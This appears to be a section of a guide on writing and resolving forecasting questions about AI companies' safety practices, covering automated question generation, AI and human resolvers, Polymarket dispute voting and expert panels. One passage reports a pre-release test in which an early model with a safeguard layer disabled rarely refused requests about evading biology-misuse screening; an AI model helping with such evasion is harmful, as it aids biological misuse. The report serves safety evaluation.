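Fifty cases are a lot for one question, but a writer with five related questions can use ten for each and pool the results. For a single question, ten cases are usually enough to show where the wording fails, and the cases readers disagree on matter more than the agreement statistic. With three or more readers, the writer can measure agreement with Fleiss's kappa, or with Krippendorff's alpha if some readers skip cases.

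### FutureSearch's automated version

FutureSearch has automated much of this work. Its paper *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes how AI agents wrote, checked and later resolved questions about the last months of 2025. The agents started from 2,500 "seeds" (2,000 news articles and 500 notes on the expected revenue of large American companies).

| Stage | Number |
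|---|---|
| Seeds | 2,500 |
| Drafts with full criteria | 14,073 |
| Questions left after the checks and the removal of duplicates | 1,499 |

Separate AI agents checked three things:

- Quality: would more research improve a forecast, and could two good forecasters reasonably differ by 20 points?
- Ambiguity: does the draft define its terms, thresholds and time zones, and would ten people who saw the source broadly agree on the answer?
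- Resolvability: does the source exist, can the agent open it now and read the current value, and will it still be there when the question resolves?

A draft had to get the top rating on all three. FutureSearch kept only about one draft in nine, and explains in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that checking a question is much easier than writing a good one. Ryan Adler, who leads the question team at the forecasting company Good Judgment, reached a harsher verdict in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* (2025), which looked at questions that four leading chatbots wrote about the war in Ukraine. Gemini's questions depended on exact casualty counts being available, and Claude's set a 50% threshold for sanctions without any way to measure them. Grok's questions would often resolve only long after the fighting ended. The two findings may be compatible, because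 Adler judged raw drafts and FutureSearch's checkers threw most of theirs away.

FutureSearch then had people check samples of the questions that survived.

| Measure | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that experts accepted | 75.2% | 149 questions |
| Questions they found trivial or uninteresting | 16.8% | The same |
| Questions they found ambiguous or otherwise flawed | 8.1% | The same |
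| Estimated share needing annulment | 3.9% (95% interval: 1.1–8.4%) | 3 of 100 questions |
| Estimated error rate of the AI resolver | 4.9% (95% interval: 1.6–9.8%) | 4 of 100 questions |
| Average time to resolve a question by hand | 13 minutes | The same 100 |

The estimates are slightly higher than the raw counts because FutureSearch's method in effect adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each sample. Three failures in 100 become 4/102, or 3.9%.

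FutureSearch compares this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus, but it gives no source for that figure, which also falls inside the interval for its own rate. The figure has some independent support, since Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions (about 9%) in a tournament for AI forecasters in early 2026. So the automated questions were probably no worse than those on Metaculus and may have been better, but 100 questions are too few to be sure.

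The experts called 8.1% of questions ambiguous or flawed, but only 3% of the other sample needed annulment. The gap could be due to chance. It could also arise because an ambiguous question often resolves without trouble when the case its wording leaves unclear never happens. The ambiguity may still have made the forecasts worse. A low annulment rate is therefore weaker evidence of good wording than agreement among readers on how hard cases should resolve.

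Of the three questions that had to be annulled, one failed because a US government shutdown stopped data collection. The other two relied on sources that didn't publish the necessary information, a problem the resolvability checker was supposed to catch.

### How the AI resolver went wrong

Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question. They disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. In the sample that an expert checked, the system gave two wrong answers and failed to annul two of the three questions that should have been annulled.

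The AI resolver annulled only five questions, all because of Opus. If 3% of the set really needed annulment, it should have annulled about 45. Gemini tended to trust search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Someone who judged the questions only by the number annulled would have thought them nearly perfect.

The agents had the most trouble with two kinds of question. One kind required searching a database. For example, when asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list, the Gemini agents got it wrong because they relied on ordinary search results. The other kind required showing that something obscure had not happened, which newspapers rarely report. One such question asked whether the EU or Italy would publish a tender to extend a particular undersea cable.

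### Does this carry over to safety practices?

FutureSearch sorted its questions into twelve topics, including regulation, court cases, the war in Gaza and hurricanes. None was about AI companies, and most of the published examples concern official decisions, public events or regular statistics. The 3.9% figure is therefore weak evidence about questions on private conduct.

The checkers widen the gap. They rejected any draft unless an agent was almost certain to find its source, so questions such as whether a company skipped a test would rarely have survived. A system with 14,073 drafts to choose from can be that strict, but someone who wants to know about oversight at three particular companies has to get a question on that subject to work.

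Questions about safety practice also often resemble the second kind that the agents handled badly, because a No depends on finding no reports of something few people would report. Kota found a similar weakness with a question about whether the S&P 500 stock index would pass a certain level in 2025. It did, but the search had turned up only old forecasts, and all three models took the lack of later data as a No. An AI resolver could make the same mistake about an unpublicized safety drill. In the same test, the weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of company questions, of which there were only 50. Current models would probably do better, since two of the three tested were small or old even then, but they still couldn't find records that a company never published.

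Parts of the method carry over. Opening the source and reading today's value takes a few minutes and would have exposed the problem with the Kalshi market. The 13-minute average is a useful benchmark. If a volunteer needs an hour to resolve a past case, the question probably needs a better source or fewer conditions.

### AI systems as question checkers

Several projects from later in 2026 also use AI to write or check questions, but so far they offer little evidence about safety practices. *WorldReasoner* (2026) scores drafts for clarity, measurability, answerability and timing. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) produced 287 questions in nine areas, such as finance, health and technology. FutureSearch's later collection contains 1,907 questions, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*.

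*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) comes closest to this subject. It describes a system that turns research documents into forecasting questions, including some on AI governance. One agent reviews each draft as an expert would, and another looks for loopholes, extreme outcomes and sources that might fail. A third then rewrites or rejects the flawed drafts. The system has produced 16 finished questions, but their deadlines are in late 2027, so nobody yet knows how many will resolve cleanly.

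*CruxBench* (2026) deals with missed annulments by telling its AI resolver to answer "not resolvable" if the criteria are unclear, the evidence is indirect or nobody has reported the event. This rule would probably have caught more of FutureSearch's bad questions. It could annul too many questions about safety practices, though, because many of them are meant to resolve No when there is no report. The resolver's instructions therefore need to specify when a missing report means No and when it makes the question unresolvable.

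How well an AI checker works depends on what the writer asks it to do. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to predict which markets would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With web access, the best model matched the final ruling in 89.6% of 259 past disputes. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from outside events rather than the wording. That seems too strong, because Mahrous and Di Pietro could rank markets by their risk of dispute using only information available at launch. The riskiest 5% contained 27% of all disputes, although more than 98% of markets in that group had none.

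A good way to test a draft question is to have a model invent 20 awkward cases, ask several other models to resolve them separately, and see where their answers differ. This works better than asking a model, "Is this question ambiguous?" Agreement between models is less reassuring than agreement between people with different backgrounds, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In Kota's test, Meta's Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek's model was wrong.

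### A checklist for a draft about a safety practice

| Check | The draft is ready if |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The writer can say whose opinion a Yes would change, and about what |
| Title | Someone who reads only the title would expect the answer that the criteria give |
| Act | The answer depends on what a company does or publishes, not on its attitude |
| Terms | Words such as "pause", "review" and "independent" have definitions in the text |
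| Actors | It names the companies or gives a rule, and covers mergers and successors |
| Dates | It gives one deadline for the event and one for the evidence, with a time zone |
| Silence | It states the answer if nobody reports anything, and the title reflects that |
| Source | The writer has opened it today and found the relevant passage, and there is a fallback |
| Company documents | She has saved the text and ruled on what happens if the company rewrites or deletes it |
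| Annulment | It is about equally likely whether the true answer is Yes or No |
| Past cases | The criteria give a sensible answer for at least three real events |
| Awkward cases | They also do so for at least five invented ones, including a partial success and a late disclosure |
| Readers | Two outsiders, working separately, agree on every case that could plausibly happen |
| Effort | Resolving a typical case takes about 15 minutes or less |

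## Choosing who decides the outcome

A question should name its resolver before it opens, because the resolver decides the outcome. Two careful readers can agree on every test case and still have no say in it.

| Resolver | How it works | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | An employee applies the written criteria | Staff time, so Metaculus usually rejects questions that need more than about 15 minutes | Staff may lack the expertise to judge a technical claim |
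| The question's author | The person who wrote the question declares the answer | Almost nothing | The author loses interest, has a bet on the outcome, or misremembers what she meant |
| Expert council | Named specialists give a judgment | Hours of busy people's time | Experts disagree, drop out, or have ties to the companies |
| Vote of token holders | Owners of a cryptocurrency vote on disputed answers | A bond from each side and several days' delay | A few large holders decide, sometimes with money on the outcome |
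| AI system | A model looks for evidence and applies the criteria | Little per question, plus people's time to check a sample | It struggles to show that something obscure never happened |

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions. Authors can resolve their own private questions and share them with up to 19 other people, but forecasts on these don't count toward anyone's overall score. Administrators follow the written criteria where possible but have some discretion. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, they try to replace it with a functional equivalent unless the question forbids this. For a question about OpenAI's old Preparedness Scorecard, they would have had to decide whether the later Capabilities Reports were equivalent. Kalshi also relies on its staff's judgment, according to Astral Codex Ten.

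On Manifold, the question's author decides how it resolves. That works well for a question about whether she will finish her thesis, since she knows best. It is riskier for a question about Company X's oversight, because she may have strong opinions about the company or may have left the site by the time the question is due to resolve.

### Parallel Forecast's Resolution Council

Staff and AI systems are best suited to deciding questions whose answers they can look up. In 2019, Parallel Forecast, the project behind the shared dictionary of AI terms, set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to decide questions whose answers nobody can look up.

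One such question is about what AI could do if somebody tried. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 2000 that by 2020 an AI would be able to learn the board game Othello by playing against itself and become better than any human. The methods available in 2020 were very probably good enough, but nobody had built a powerful Othello player that way, so a strict resolver would have said No. A council could instead judge whether the experiment would have worked. It could also judge whether Company X's defenses would have stopped a criminal gang that never attacked.

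Parallel Forecast also wanted the council to handle three other kinds of question:

- whether results on one test are comparable with results on the test that replaced it
- whether a system meets a loosely defined term, such as having no "hard-coded domain knowledge"
- how plausible a research plan will seem to a particular evaluator in three years

The members were AI researchers who volunteered. Any forecasting project could send them a case through an online form, and Parallel Forecast would choose among the requests if there were too many. It set no limit on the number of judges, since it could randomly pick who voted on each case. It also recommended choosing evaluators whose opinions are harder to forecast than the event.

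The council launched as a trial and doesn't seem to have become a lasting service. Four years later, the list *AI safety forecasting questions* still proposed a resolution council for such questions. Metaculus now uses the idea on a small scale, assigning a Resolution Council, which can be a single person, to questions it thinks could be in the site's top 1% for impact. The members are named in the question's criteria and choose the answer that fits the question best. Metaculus may replace any member who isn't available. That could matter for a question that resolves in 2034, because forecasters who trust the members named today can't know who might replace them.

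### A vote of token holders

Polymarket sends its disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. In mid-2026, a market on the site resolved in these steps, according to Polymarket:

1. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the answer by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
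3. A first challenge leads to a second proposal, with another two hours for challenges.
4. A second challenge starts a debate of 24 to 48 hours, in which people post evidence on the chat service Discord.
5. UMA holders vote over about 48 hours, and those with more tokens have more votes.
6. If the proposer wins, he gets back his bond and half of the challenger's. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens.

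A market that goes through every step takes about three or four days. The fixed $750 bond makes a challenge much more attractive to large traders than to small ones. Leaving out any reward, a trader who would gain $200 from a different answer needs at least a 79% chance of winning to justify risking the bond, while one who would gain $100,000 needs less than a 1% chance.

The process can fail before anyone votes. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process*, part of an account of a baseball market that resolved wrongly, points out that the system depends on someone being available to dispute a wrong proposal. A popular market will have many people watching during the two-hour dispute window, but a small one about an AI company's safety committee may have none.

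When a dispute does reach a vote, a handful of people can decide it. Nine wallets cast roughly half of all votes in Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*. In April 2026, voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in combined trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. A Wall Street Journal investigation that May found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half the votes in most disputes, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale*. The Journal also linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome, according to Chepkova's (2026) *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

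Concentrated voting power lets one person do a lot of damage, though it doesn't prove that the votes are wrong, since the largest holders may also be the most careful. Traders put $7 million into a market on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal. The two sides had reached no agreement, but the market resolved Yes after a large UMA holder cast a substantial number of votes for that outcome (Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*). Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds.

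The penalty for losing is supposed to keep voters honest, because people who can't coordinate may all expect one another to choose the true answer. But if the owners of a few wallets hold half the votes, the safest choice is whatever those owners will choose. A lopsided result is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. The votes on the Iran and Strategy contracts were nearly unanimous, but reasonable people disagreed with the results.

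UMA token holders would be a poor choice to decide most questions about safety practices, because owning the token doesn't help a person judge whether an AI monitor worked. Polymarket may also change the process. *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026) reports that the company was testing a rebuilt system in October with modular "oracles", the components that supply a market's answer.

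### The letter or the intent

Forecasters need to know how any resolver will decide when a question's wording and purpose support different answers. Some forecasters want purpose to carry more weight than it does on Metaculus, because spelling out every detail can make a question worse.

One example is a question about whether Democrats would pass a particular gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 votes in the Senate. The question is clear, but it would resolve No if Congress folded the bill into a larger one or passed a similar bill from a moderate Republican. Asking whether Congress will enact "a bill such as H.R. 2280" comes closer to what people want to know. But somebody then has to decide which bills are similar enough, and even supporters of this approach concede that the narrow version probably works better under Metaculus' current rules.

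Their compromise is to let the intent settle unclear wording but never override clear wording. Skeptics reply that wording can be clear to one forecaster and unclear to another, so the resolver still has to decide which rule applies. They also think flexible rules work only in small groups of like-minded people, and that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional silly answer.

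A recent safety test shows how the rules differ. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the group tested whether an OpenAI model could help people misuse biology. SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17, and SecureBio published its findings on December 2.

Suppose someone had asked in early October whether outsiders would test the model in time for OpenAI to fix any problems. The resolution criteria might have required an outside group to "publish" its findings before the release, or only to "report" them.

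| Rule | "Publish" | "Report" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the letter | No | Unclear, because SecureBio had reported to OpenAI but not to the public |
| Follow the intent | Yes | Yes |
| Use the intent only if the wording is unclear | No | Yes |

Under the first rule, the resolver would probably annul the "report" version. Judging by the intent gives a sensible answer here, because the test led to a fix. SecureBio found that an early version of the model, with a separate layer of safeguards switched off, rarely refused requests about evading the screening meant to catch misuse. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all such requests.

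The compromise seems best for questions about safety practices, provided the writer states her intent in the criteria. One sentence is enough, such as "This question is about whether outsiders test the model early enough for the company to act on the results." Without it, the resolver has to guess what she meant, and two resolvers could guess differently.

### Asking what a panel will say

Forecasters can also predict how a panel will later judge an event. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters that began in June 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would then choose each description as the best match. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress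 and 28% would choose slow progress.

When the institute published its first results that November, it wrote that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. Critics objected that this left out the words "best matching", even though actual progress might not fit any of the descriptions well. They also objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. For example, if everyone expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, that candidate may be almost certain to win the election.

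The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to say so anyway. The average share she expects is

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17%.

If she had given rapid progress a 90% chance, the same calculation would give 73%. Doubts about the panel's judgment pull both answers toward the middle, so readers who treat them as probabilities will think she is less sure than she is. If she expects the whole panel to get it right, the average share she expects equals her probability, but she may still not know whether to give the average share or the most likely one. With a 51% chance of rapid progress, the average would be 51% and the most likely share would be 100%.

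The institute quickly agreed to restore the missing qualifier. One of the report's authors at first maintained that the figures could still be presented as probabilities, but by early December the institute had reworded the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. The institute said the error did not affect the major findings, according to titotal's summary in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

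One advantage of the format is that a survey can score and reward answers to a question with no objective answer. titotal recommends asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored, which would distinguish beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. Another option is to ask how likely it is that more than half the panel will choose rapid progress. The expert in the example would answer 10%, which matches her own belief, because she expects the majority to be right. A question about whether most of a panel will call Company X's oversight adequate would work the same way, as long as its title mentions the panel.

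### Can experts agree on what good safety work is?

A panel's verdict means little if another panel would have reached the opposite one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI safety researchers agree about the quality of research proposals. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four reading each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

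The researchers' preferences were compared two proposals at a time, so random answers would agree half the time.

| Judgments compared | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those made with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test, chosen for a clear difference in score | 77% (estimate) |

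Discussion alone did not increase agreement between separate pairs of researchers. Agreement rose only among judgments that a researcher felt strongly about, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. The 77% applies to cases that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher was confident and saw a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, but a resolver can't discard the difficult cases in this way.

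AI judges did worse. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most other models did about as well as chance. Some models changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped order.

These results may understate what a panel could do. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. About 37% of the disagreements came from misreading, confusing text, uncertainty about how well a proposal answered its prompt, or not knowing about earlier work, and some of these would be easy to prevent. Another 44% came from differing expectations about how AI behaves or views of what matters, which more time might not settle.

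Judging what a company has done should also be easier than guessing which research will succeed. Even so, a writer should ask her panel for narrow judgments, such as whether a reviewer could have stopped an agent in time, rather than whether a company's safety work was good.

Adding judges helps only if each one is better than chance. If each member of a panel independently has a 77% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right 92% of the time. If each has a 53% chance, the majority will be right only 56% of the time. The writer can estimate how accurate the judges are by testing them on past cases.

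### When someone disputes an answer

The resolver should publish a procedure for disputes before the question opens. This one draws mainly on the practice of Metaculus:

1. **Clarify early or not at all.** A clarification is fairest when the question has just opened, when its criteria contradict each other, or when it adds detail without changing the meaning much. If it would move most forecasts by more than a few points, it changes the question. Polymarket's late ruling on the Strategy contract would have failed this test.
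2. **Log every change.** The log should give the time, the old and new wording, the reason, and the forecast just before the change. Forecasters should get a notice, since many never reread a question.
3. **Resolve with reasons.** The resolver quotes the phrase that decided the answer, names the evidence, and allows a week for objections. If the answer became known before the question closed, she moves the closing time back so that late forecasts don't count.
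4. **Annul only if no reading is clearly better.** Metaculus once asked whether Facebook would add a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, which the author didn't know, and the question closed without an answer. Before annulling, the resolver should also ask whether she would have done the same if the event had gone the other way.
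5. **Re-resolve if the answer was wrong.** Metaculus can correct an answer that was mistaken given the evidence available at the time. Evidence that appears later should change the answer only if the criteria allow for it, as they might for an election result that officials later revise.

If nobody raises a problem with a question while it is open, Metaculus demands stronger evidence from people who complain about it after the question closes. This encourages forecasters to report problems early rather than wait until they know whether they have lost.

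Suppose a forecaster complains that a question about Company X's oversight doesn't define "review". If the question opened last week, the resolver can add a definition and log the change. If it opened a year ago and forecasters have relied on two different meanings, the resolver should leave the text alone, open a new question that defines the term, and annul the old one if the two meanings lead to different answers.

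### Resolvers with ties to the companies

The people who know most about AI companies' safety practices often work for those companies, own shares in them, or depend on them for access or grants. A rival's employee has the opposite conflict of interest. Forecasting platforms also have ties they should disclose. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so a Metaculus question about the institute's AI Safety Index should mention the connection. An AI resolver can raise the same problem, for instance if a Claude model has to decide whether Anthropic broke a promise.

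A few biased votes can matter a great deal. Suppose five people have to decide whether Company X supervised its AI agents properly, and each independent judge has a 30% chance of saying yes. If all five are independent, the chance that a majority says yes is 16%. If two of them work for Company X and always say yes, only one of the other three has to join them, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.7³ = 66%.

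Judges should declare any jobs, shares, grants and bets that depend on the companies in the question, and the platform should publish how each judge voted. Anyone with a direct stake shouldn't vote. Question writers should also specify in the criteria who replaces a judge who takes a job at one of the companies, which is likely if a panel of AI safety experts has to last for several years.

Excluding everyone with ties to the company could leave nobody on the panel who understands how the company works. Company X's two employees could still explain its records and answer questions without voting. If the three independent judges decide by majority and the explanations don't sway them, the chance of a yes falls to 22%.
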